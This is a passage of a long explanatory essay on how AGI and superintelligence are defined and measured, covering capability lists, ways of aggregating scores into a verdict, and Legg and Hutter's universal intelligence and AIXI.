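Only some of the available results would change the AGI score. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Astra could not score higher. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals and rules the player must work out without instructions. That is evidence of on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost three points. Astra's total would almost certainly be above GPT-5's 57, but the margin depends mainly on memory, vision and speed, where GPT-5 lost most of its points.

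Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, also wrote the essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* with a science writer (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). In it, he put the chance of a system scoring at least 95 at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

No score on this scale would identify a superintelligence, because a system that matched a well-educated adult in every domain would score 100, and so would one that also surpassed every living mathematician and historian. Hendrycks and colleagues list superintelligence as a related concept, but they define it in Bostrom's words from 2014, without using their ten domains.

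### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) includes superintelligence in a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms all humans. At each level, a system can be narrow, meaning it does a particular task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

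AlphaFold and Stockfish are superhuman and narrow on this grid, while Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at the emerging level of general AI. Artificial superintelligence is the cell that is both superhuman and general. This definition is less open to interpretation than "greatly exceeds", but it doesn't require a large margin, because a system qualifies by outperforming everyone by any amount. Percentiles can't express a larger margin, since no system can outperform more than 100 percent of people.

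Morris and colleagues vary the reference group with the task. They would compare a system's English writing only with adults who are literate and fluent in English, so a competent system has to beat half of the people who can do the task, which is harder than beating half of all adults. They did not, however, supply a list of tasks. Without one, a grader can easily rate Stockfish, which only plays chess, but has no agreed way to decide whether a chatbot is competent at "most" cognitive tasks.

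### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper that Morris co-wrote, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including the AGI score, do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others.

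Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. A student who correctly predicts which of their exam answers are wrong has some of it, and so does a model that is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. The AGI score has no separate domain for metacognition, attention or social cognition, although it covers parts of them under other headings. Conversely, Burnell and colleagues have no separate faculty for reading, which they place under perception, or for speed. They think testers should measure speed everywhere, but it depends partly on hardware and the network. They list movement of a body or robot arm under generation, while Hendrycks and colleagues excluded motor skills. Touch and smell get only a brief mention as abilities that might be useful, for instance to a machine that helps with cooking.

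They also do not list creativity separately, because people disagree so much about what makes a new work good. They leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do, though they regard these as critical for decisions about deployment. A system's profile would not show its willingness to take risks, for example.

To use the list, testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that they could not have appeared in its training data. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that scores below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness. One that scores at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost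 anyone in the sample.

Outperforming almost anyone in such a sample is still a modest standard for specialised work. If fewer than one adult in a hundred is a lawyer, a machine could read contracts better than 99 percent of adults and still read them worse than every lawyer. *Levels of AGI* largely avoids this problem by comparing systems with skilled people, but testers must then find skilled people for every task. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, and noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Adding one participant can raise the maximum a lot but barely changes the median.

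The framework's three published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Nobody could yet fill in a complete profile for a real system, because existing benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework for Google, they also launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Whether human abilities describe a machine

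The factors in CHC theory summarise how people differ from one another. Vocabulary and reading may go together because children who read a lot improve at both, and a machine with a different history need not show the same pattern. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for writing, including essays, but none for tasks with letters, such as counting the r's in "raspberry". People hardly ever show this combination, since children learn their letters first. Language models show it because they receive text in chunks that often span several letters.

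Abilities that are distinct in people may also be inseparable in a model. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), notes that people with brain damage can lose language but still do mathematics and play chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) looked for factors by comparing models instead of people. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single component captured 90 percent of the variation.

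Burnell and colleagues reply that their list concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. A driving examiner can use the same checklist for a human and a self-driving car, even though an eye and a camera work differently. This reply is good as long as the examiner tests every item, but it is weaker when a few tests stand in for a whole ability, as they do in any practical intelligence test. A psychologist can estimate an adult's reading ability from a vocabulary score because the two were correlated in thousands of adults tested earlier. Nobody knows in advance which correlations will hold for a new model.

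Human tests also omit abilities that nearly all adults have. If all 1,000 people in the earlier example pass a fifth test, their scores on it do not vary, so it can't correlate with anything and no factor will include it. Test designers have little use for such an item because it doesn't distinguish between people, but a machine might fail it. Memory tests, for example, measure how many new word pairs a person retains, but not whether the person remembers having had a conversation yesterday, because designers can assume that a healthy adult will.

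Both lists partly correct this. Hendrycks and colleagues include questions almost any adult would find trivial, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Burnell and colleagues draw on laboratory experiments and on studies of patients, which can reveal an ability everyone has by showing what happens when someone loses it. Their list includes keeping a goal in mind and knowing that a hidden object still exists. They also insist on tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. But an easy ability gets onto a list only if someone thinks of it, often after a model has failed at it.

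### Whether the tests measure what their names suggest

The same test can measure different things in a person and a machine. In one working-memory task in the AGI score, the system receives the list 10, 20, 30 and must add 40 and reverse the order. A person who hears the numbers must remember them, but a language model can refer back to them in its input at every step. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text. It can clearly do the task, but its score may provide little evidence about the limits that working-memory tests measure in people.

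Tools cause a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. The software around a model can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent when the model carried forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. At the low reasoning effort setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 percent, respectively. Each score therefore partly reflects the software, not just Astra's reasoning ability.

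Hendrycks and colleagues call using a strength to cover for a weakness a "capability contortion", and they think this creates a brittle illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because people will use it in that form and its parts often can't be separated. An office assistant with amnesia, for example, might write everything down and check the notebook before each task. An employer deciding whether to hire the assistant should test the person with the notebook, while someone trying to predict what will go wrong would also want to know what happens when the notebook gets too long to read. Neither test can replace the other, and anyone publishing a score should make clear which test it comes from.

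Hendrycks and colleagues would rephrase questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. Burnell and colleagues would use private questions in several formats, have outsiders check them, and give human participants the same tools as the machine. These precautions are good defences against cheating and against scores that depend on a question's format, but they do not establish that a system with a high score on a set of planning tasks will plan well at work. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to demonstrate such links for each of the ten faculties.

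### Whose list it is

Every list also reflects what its authors think is important. In the AGI score, planning, keeping a musical beat and moving a mouse pointer quickly are each worth one point. Probably none of the 33 authors thinks these abilities matter equally. They have equal weight because Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain ten points, to favour breadth, and then divided those points among its parts. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, that their examples are specific to English, and that some of their questions about culture centre on the United States.

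*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same CHC theory and arrives at a very different yardstick. It keeps five domains and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, on the grounds that having a body is central to human cognition:

*G* = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

Under one weighting, a system with perfect cognitive scores but no ability to sense or move gets 0.5. The AGI score doesn't count physical skills, so a system with no body could get 100 percent. No experiment could show which weighting is correct, because the choice depends on what should count as general intelligence, not on what a system can do.

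Burnell and colleagues include deception and persuasion in social cognition, one of their ten faculties, and note that either could be considered harmful depending on the context. A system that became better at deceiving people would therefore score higher on their scale. Including deception is defensible in an inventory of human abilities, but it would be odd in a list of goals for machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the question of whether a system has an ability that it uses only when someone prompts it. The AGI score leaves this choice unstated.

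The usual reply is that any test of general ability involves choosing which abilities to include and how to weight them, and that these choices should be stated openly. School exams also reflect somebody's view of what children should learn, and they are still informative. This is a good reason to publish a score for each ability rather than only a total, since readers can then apply their own weights, though they can't do so for abilities left off the list.

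## How scores on a list are combined into one verdict

Readers can weigh the scores in a published capability profile however they like, but deciding whether a system is a superintelligence requires a yes or a no. An aggregation rule turns the scores into that answer, and sensible rules can give different answers for the same system.

An expert human scores 1 on each of five abilities in an imaginary list. System A scores 3, 3, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, so it is three times as good as the expert at three of them and half as good at the other two. System B scores 1.1 on all five. Many abilities have no scale on which "three times as good" makes sense, but this example assumes that these five do.

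### When every rule agrees

One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. B dominates the expert, so no rule will put the expert ahead of B as long as a better score on an item can never lower the total. We can therefore settle that comparison without choosing a rule. GPT-5 also dominates GPT-4 on the ten-domain AGI score, where it is ahead in seven domains and level in three.

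Neither A nor B dominates the other, and the same is true of A and the expert. Dominance is therefore a partial order, meaning it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

Longer lists leave more pairs of systems unranked. If two systems each had an even chance of being ahead on every item, independently, the chance that one dominated the other would be 1 in 16 on a list of five items and 1 in 512 on a list of ten. Real scores are correlated, because a better model tends to be better at most things, so dominance is more common than this. But on a list of thousands of tasks, a system fails to dominate an expert who is still ahead on even one. A definition that requires only "virtually all" tasks avoids this problem, but someone has to choose a rule for what counts as "virtually all".

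### Five rules and two winners

| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.0 | 1.1 | A |
| Geometric mean | 1.47 | 1.1 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 1.0 | 1.1 | B |
| Lowest item | 0.5 | 1.1 | B |
| Share of items above the expert | 60% | 100% | B |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, which for system A is 10 ÷ 5 = 2. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, which for A is the fifth root of 6.75, or about 1.47. The harmonic mean is 5 divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. A's three strong items contribute ⅓ each to that sum and its two weak ones contribute 2 each, so the result is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. A is therefore twice as good as the expert by the arithmetic mean but only level with the expert by the harmonic mean.

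All three means belong to one family, the generalized means:

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest item score as *p* falls without limit. The lower *p* is, the more a weak item lowers the combined score. The ranking of A and B reverses at a *p* of about −0.73, and the usual definitions of superintelligence give no basis for choosing a *p* above or below that value.

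The ranking produced by the arithmetic mean can also depend on which humans are the baseline that scores 1. Suppose an ordinary adult matches the expert on the first three items but is only a tenth as good on the last two, more specialised items. Measured against the ordinary adult, A scores 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, and B scores 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 11 and 11. Their averages are now 3.8 and 5.06, so B now ranks above A, although neither system has changed. The geometric mean avoids this problem because changing the baseline multiplies both systems' results by the same factor, which keeps their order the same.

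Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, describe a related problem with averages. Even if two tasks appear to use the same scale, progress may be easier on one, and the easier progress then counts for more in the average.

### Dividing the list differently

Suppose the fourth item is social skill, and a tester replaces it with three items: negotiating, comforting someone and telling a joke. A scores 0.5 on each, as it did on the original item. Its arithmetic mean falls from 2.0 to 11 ÷ 7, or about 1.57, although the system has not changed. Its geometric mean falls from 1.47 to 1.08, which puts it behind B.

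Splitting a strong item has the opposite effect. Suppose the first item is mathematics, and the tester divides it into algebra, geometry and calculus. If A scores 3 on each, A's harmonic mean rises from 1.0 to about 1.24, and A moves ahead of B. Whoever writes the list can therefore choose the winner under either of these rules without changing any scores.

The tester could restore the original means by giving each new item a third of the old item's weight. But this helps only if the original five items were the right units, and there is no obvious reason to think they were. Dominance and the lowest item don't have this problem, because neither changes when one item is split into three equal ones.

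### A penalty for imbalance

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies the generalized means to the ten-domain AGI score, which is an arithmetic mean. Instead of choosing one value of *p*, it takes the average of the results for all values from −1 to 1:

Coherence-adjusted score = ½ ∫ *M*ₚ d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

GPT-5 drops from 58 percent to 24 percent, and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. (The paper starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, not 57.)

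Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for long-term memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and calculating the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. The paper therefore replaces every zero with what is in effect a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. If the paper used a hundredth instead, the geometric mean would be 39 percent, and the coherence-adjusted score would be about 36 percent rather than 24. A memory test with a few dozen questions could not distinguish a millionth from a hundredth, so the coherence-adjusted score depends heavily on a value that was not measured.

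The paper also simulates a successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent for memory storage. Its ordinary average is 61 percent, three points higher than GPT-5's. By the paper's formula, its coherence-adjusted score is about 55 percent, more than double GPT-5's. A developer who wanted to raise the adjusted score should therefore work on the worst domain first, which is what the measure is meant to encourage.

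The level at which one applies the penalty also matters. GPT-5 gets 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning, but it scores zero on one of the domain's five skills, adapting to a changing rule. A weighted geometric mean of the five skills gives 19 percent, and an unweighted one gives about 5. Visual processing falls from 40 percent to about 1. If one divides abilities finely enough, almost every domain will contain a zero, and the penalty will leave very little of the score.

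### Whether weaknesses should count for more

The case for penalizing uneven scores is that abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason and lasting memory to learn, and in engineered systems the weakest component often limits the whole system. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* adds that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and that extreme imbalance usually goes with impairment. If so, an average overstates what a lopsided system can do, because a high score in mathematics can offset a score of zero in memory.

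The dependence between abilities is a good reason for some penalty, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. The correlation between abilities in humans is a weaker reason, because machines may not show the same pattern.

As further support, the paper notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, and that these results are closer to GPT-5's 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale and a different floor would have put GPT-5 at 36 percent.

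Whether to penalize a low score on one item depends on what the verdict is for. A travel agent who is superb at finding flights but can't remember which city the client asked for will do the whole job badly, so a low score on one item should lower the total. A research group that only wants a theorem proved doesn't need its system to have a sense of rhythm. A penalty suits the "general" in artificial general intelligence, since a general system is supposed to do whole jobs without help. It is less suited to estimating how much a system could accomplish, because users can choose tasks the system is good at or pair it with a person or another system that covers its weaknesses.

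### Machines against teams of specialists

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model from Google DeepMind that includes such pairings, in which firms hire people and rent copies of an AI. Each person or AI has a score for each kind of productive work and one for coordination, the ability to work well with others. In the main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills, because a firm that writes good software but incomprehensible manuals is held back by the manuals.

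A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence" because it belongs to the team and not to any one member.

The convex hull of a group of people is the set of average profiles that mixtures of them could produce. On a graph with coding along the bottom and writing up the side, the hull of the coders and writers is the straight line from (9, 1) to (1, 9). The example also includes coordinators, who score 1 on both skills but are good at helping others work together. Adding them turns the line into a triangle with its third corner at (1, 1).

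Imas and colleagues define a "minimal AGI" as an AI that lies within the hull of human capabilities, and a superintelligent AI as one that dominates the hull. They call an AI "supercompetent" if it is better than every human in every productive domain.

For the productive skills, dominating every possible mixture of people is equivalent to beating every individual at everything, because the hull includes each individual and an average can never exceed its highest member. In this definition, superintelligence adds only coordination to supercompetence. Coordination is one of the scores an AI must dominate, but it is not a productive domain.

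Three imaginary systems show where teams do make a difference.

| Profile | Coding | Writing | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder or writer alone | 9 or 1 | 1 or 9 | 1.8 |
| Mixed team | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| System C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| System D | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| System E | 10 | 10 | 10 |

C is more than twice as competent as any individual human but loses to the mixed team, so a tester who compared it only with individuals would overestimate how well it would do against a company. D is more competent than any mixture of these people, but it is not superintelligent because the coder is still better at coding and the writer at writing. Only E is supercompetent, and it is superintelligent if it also coordinates better than everyone.

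D lies outside the hull but does not dominate it, so by these definitions it is neither a minimal AGI nor a superintelligence. In their worked example, Imas and colleagues use a looser definition of minimal AGI, which covers any AI that is at least as good as the average person working alone but not better than the best human at every task. This definition would include D. They also make superintelligence harder to reach by requiring the AI to coordinate so well that output per copy keeps rising however large the firm gets. That requirement does not compare the AI with humans.

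Averaging is also a strange way to describe a team. If the coder does all the coding and the writer does all the writing, the finished product could have code and a manual that each score 9. The average scores of 5 and 5 are right only if all workers share every task, including the ones they do badly, and Imas and colleagues acknowledge that assigning people to their best tasks can raise output. Genewein and colleagues judge a collective by the best result it could achieve, so they would presumably put the team much closer to (9, 9), and D would lose to a team that it beats in the table.

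In the model, an AI can also be dominant without making everyone redundant. In one simulation, the AI scores 12 on both tasks and coordinates better than any human. The coordinators lose their jobs, but all twelve coders and writers keep theirs because copies of the AI cost money to run. Imas and colleagues warn that this describes an AI close to the threshold, and that they did not consider what happens if it improves further.

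### Margin and coverage

Dominance allows no exceptions and requires no particular margin. A rule for systems that "greatly" exceed humans at "nearly all" tasks needs a number for each quoted term. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) contains the most explicit attempt to supply these numbers, as part of a scale that runs from fixed office automation up to superintelligence.

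The rule groups tasks into families and scores each task between 0 and 1. For each family, a tester calculates:

margin = (system's average − expert team's average) ÷ standard error of the difference

The system is ahead in a family if the margin reaches a level announced in advance, such as 2. A superintelligence must be ahead in every family. The same condition also requires coverage, the share of families in which the system is ahead, to be at least 95 percent. This is redundant because being ahead in every family makes coverage 100 percent. Chojecki notices this and keeps the 95 percent "as a reminder". Requiring the system to be ahead in every family makes the rule stricter than the definitions it seems to be making precise.

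It is much more lenient in another respect, because dividing by the standard error makes the margin measure how certain the lead is, not how large. Suppose that a system leads the experts by 0.01 on average and the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks in the family, the standard error is 0.1 ÷ √25 = 0.02 and the margin is 0.5, so the system fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.005 and the margin is 2, so the system counts as superhuman in that family even though its average lead is the same.

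In the five-item example, B would pass this rule, given enough questions, and A would fail. If any lead over the expert counts, A has a coverage of 60 percent and B has 100. If a system must be at least twice as good as the expert, A still has 60 percent but B drops to zero, so raising the required margin reverses the ranking. Neither system reaches 95 percent coverage at that higher margin. A better rule would set a minimum size for the lead, use the standard error only to check that the lead is real, and state how many families may fall short.

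Beating the experts is one of six conditions for superintelligence on this scale. The others include low cost, a steady supply of new tools that the system has found and adopted by itself, and self-improvement that does not slow down much in any family. Chojecki also combines ten aspects of a system, such as planning and memory, into one index by a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any of them makes the index zero. This is harsh, but because the index has no artificial floor, it does not depend on an invented number as the coherence-adjusted score does.

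### Counting tasks as votes

Some of these difficulties come from adding up scores that have no common scale. One way to avoid them is to use only rankings. Each task yields a ranking of the competitors from best to worst, like a voter's ballot, and a rule combines these rankings. Zhang and Hardt use this analogy to apply a result in voting theory that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

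Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine rankings of three or more models on different tasks into one overall ranking. It shows that no such rule can work for every possible set of rankings and also meet three conditions that seem hard to give up. First, no single task should decide the result regardless of the others. Second, if one model ranks above another on every task, it should also rank above it overall. Third, the overall order of two models should depend only on their order on each task, not on which other models are included.

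The last condition is usually the one that fails. It fails for A and B if a tester ranks them by how many item-by-item contests they win. A beats B on three items and loses on two, so A ranks first. If the tester adds the human expert to the comparison, A beats the expert on three items, for a total of six wins, and B beats the expert on all five, for a total of seven. Adding the human puts B ahead of A, though no score on any item has changed.

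This also happens in practice. HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, ranks models by win rate. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models in its accuracy rankings and found that adding the other four fifths substantially changed the order of those top models.

The other obvious rule, a majority vote on each pair of models, meets that condition but can produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports one in HELM's results on formal logic, with accuracy, speed and brevity each counting as one vote. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so no ranking agrees with all three results.

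However, as Zhang and Hardt state, Arrow's theorem does not apply to the means in the table above. Those means use the size of each score as well as the order, so they avoid the theorem but have the scale problem.

The theorem also covers rules that must handle every possible pattern of rankings, and Gordienko and colleagues object that no fixed set of tests produces every pattern. When they tried many combinations of models and measures on exam questions in 57 subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for random rankings. It always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, but did so only 81 percent of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The objection is correct, but it gives limited reassurance about win rates, because Gordienko and colleagues also found that adding one model could reverse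 the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

A combined ranking is fragile when tasks rank models differently, whether it comes from averages or votes. Zhang and Hardt tested this on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. For the averages, they added random labels to some tasks. If half the answers in a task's answer key are random, every model's score moves towards chance. The models keep their order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task has less influence on the average. The more the rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more its final ranking could change under such irrelevant alterations. A list of human abilities is diverse on purpose, and systems with jagged profiles rank differently from item to item, so the list's combined rankings are likely to be fragile.

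A verdict on superintelligence, however, can compare one system with one human baseline instead of ranking many competitors. With only two competitors, a simple majority of tasks meets all of Arrow's conditions, but it is far too low a standard for superintelligence. System A would beat the expert by winning three of the five items, even though it is half as good as the expert on the other two.

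## Definitions of general intelligence that do not use a human standard

Human baselines and lists of human abilities both require somebody to decide which people and which abilities count. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid those decisions with a measure that covers every task a computer could simulate and derives the weights from mathematics. (Legg later co-wrote *Levels of AGI* and *Organizing Intelligence* at Google DeepMind, which both go back to comparing machines with people.)

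*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist E. Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, L. L. Thurstone linked it to the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter noticed that many of the definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent dealing with its surroundings, connect it with success at some goal, and require the agent to adapt when the goal or the surroundings change. They combined these features by defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

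That is a fair summary of many of the seventy definitions, though Boring's and Thurstone's don't fit it. It also leaves out the idea, which several AI researchers had included, that an intelligent system makes do with limited time and resources. Although the sentence doesn't mention humans, "a wide range" is as vague as Bostrom's "virtually all domains".

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned a verbal definition of intelligence into a formula. In its framework, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment responds each time with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. An agent that noticed the coins were biased would change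 its guess. Nearly any game, exam or job fits this framework, because whoever designs the environment decides what earns a reward.

The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum of its results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total |
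| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

K is Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The program has to run on something, so the definition requires a reference machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program.

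Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for the simpler rule.

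The cap on total reward lets each environment set the timing of its rewards, so the definition doesn't need a fixed discount rate. Researchers often use such a rate to make later rewards count for less by a fixed percentage per step, but at 5 percent an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

This definition specifies several things that the verbal ones leave open. The tasks are the set of all computable environments, the aggregation rule is a weighted sum, and there is no reference group. It also scores narrow systems sensibly. Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is only one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue would rank below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation.

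The formula doesn't set a score at which superintelligence begins. Legg and Hutter also didn't know what a human would score, and they wondered whether people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would do much better than some existing learning programs. To show that a machine greatly exceeds humans on this scale, someone would still have to work out how humans score.

### AIXI

The highest possible score on this scale belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, because the formula measures this same expected reward. Legg and Hutter call AIXI a "super intelligent agent", so in their account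 superintelligence means approaching a mathematical limit instead of surpassing people.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even with K, searching through possible futures would take far too long. But a program can, in principle, come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with a program that follows a lookup table of AIXI's actions for a large number of steps and then acts arbitrarily, since the remaining rewards add almost nothing to the score.

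Although many people would hesitate to call a lookup table intelligent, Legg and Hutter accept that their definition does so, because such a table would solve a huge range of problems. They also think intelligence should not be judged relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

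### A definition that nobody can calculate

Legg and Hutter offer their measure as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test, so they reject the objection that it is useless because nobody can compute it. They compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, and no finite set of tests can confirm that. But if they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed all of them. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to define the concept properly and then look for better tests of it.

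A tester could approximate the measure by generating random programs, using each as an environment and weighting the results by program length. The tester would have to replace K with a computable measure of complexity, such as one that also counts a program's running time. A similar test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, already existed in 2007. It asks for the next letter in sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. The test gave intuitively reasonable results when people took it, but it only tests prediction, and Legg and Hutter wanted agents to act as well.

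The reply is partly convincing, since many useful concepts can't be measured exactly. But a definition that serves as a guide should at least give a single ranking of agents in principle, and this one doesn't until someone chooses the reference machine.

### Two agents that swap places

Suppose environment X rewards an agent for alternating between two buttons, and environment Y rewards it for a different pattern. On one reference machine, the shortest program for X is 3 bits long and the shortest for Y is 6 bits. Agent P has an expected reward of 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, agent Q has 0.1 in X and 0.9 in Y, and they do equally well in all other environments. The table shows what X and Y add to each agent's score.

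| Reference machine | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X takes 3 bits, Y takes 6 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.114 | 0.027 |
| X takes 6 bits, Y takes 3 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 0.027 | 0.114 |

P scores 0.9 ÷ 8 + 0.1 ÷ 64, or about 0.114, on the first machine. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, Q gets that score and P gets a lower one, although neither agent has changed. Such a machine can exist because a reference machine is in effect a programming language, and its designer decides which instructions are short.

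The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in the formula for universal intelligence, because K is an exponent there. Switching machines changes any K by at most the fixed length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. Mathematicians usually treat this change as harmless, since a few bits make no difference to a string with a complexity of a million bits. In the formula, however, a difference of 3 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 8, and one of 20 bits does so by about a million. A few bits matter most for the short programs, which carry most of the weight.

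Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter later showed how large the effect can be. For example, an agent's first action in an environment might lead either to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. One can construct a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. An agent's score then depends almost entirely on that first action, and is above 0.999 if the action leads to heaven and below 0.001 if it leads to hell.

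In "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality", Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter prove that Legg-Hutter intelligence scores depend heavily on which universal Turing machine is used to define the measure. An AIXI agent designed for one machine can score almost zero on another, and any computable agent, even one that always does nothing, can score almost the maximum on some machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", although Hutter also co-wrote the paper that proposed it.

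Dominance doesn't need weights, but Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If one agent does better than another in some environment, there is always a different environment that, once their choices differ, rewards the weaker agent's choice forever and punishes the other. So if "all tasks" meant all computable tasks, no machine could be at least as good as a human at everything, because some of those tasks reward doing what the human would do.

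The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Requiring a short translation to and from some ordinary machine might exclude them, but someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier attempt to identify the natural machines mathematically, by studying how easily machines simulate one another. It failed because the distribution it required does not exist. The proofs show that a universal intelligence score has no meaning until someone specifies the machine, but not that switching between two everyday programming languages would change which of two real systems scores higher.

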